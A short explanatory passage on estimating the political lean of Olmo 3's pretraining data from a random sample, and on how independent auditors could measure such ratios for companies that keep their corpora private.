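Ceron and colleagues needed only a random sample of 473,837 documents to estimate the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in Olmo 3's main pretraining mix, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.73 to 1.82. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes. A company that refuses to publish its corpus could still let an auditor draw a sample of this size and publish the ratio before and after filtering. The auditor would have to draw the sample, because outsiders could not check that one chosen by the company was random.
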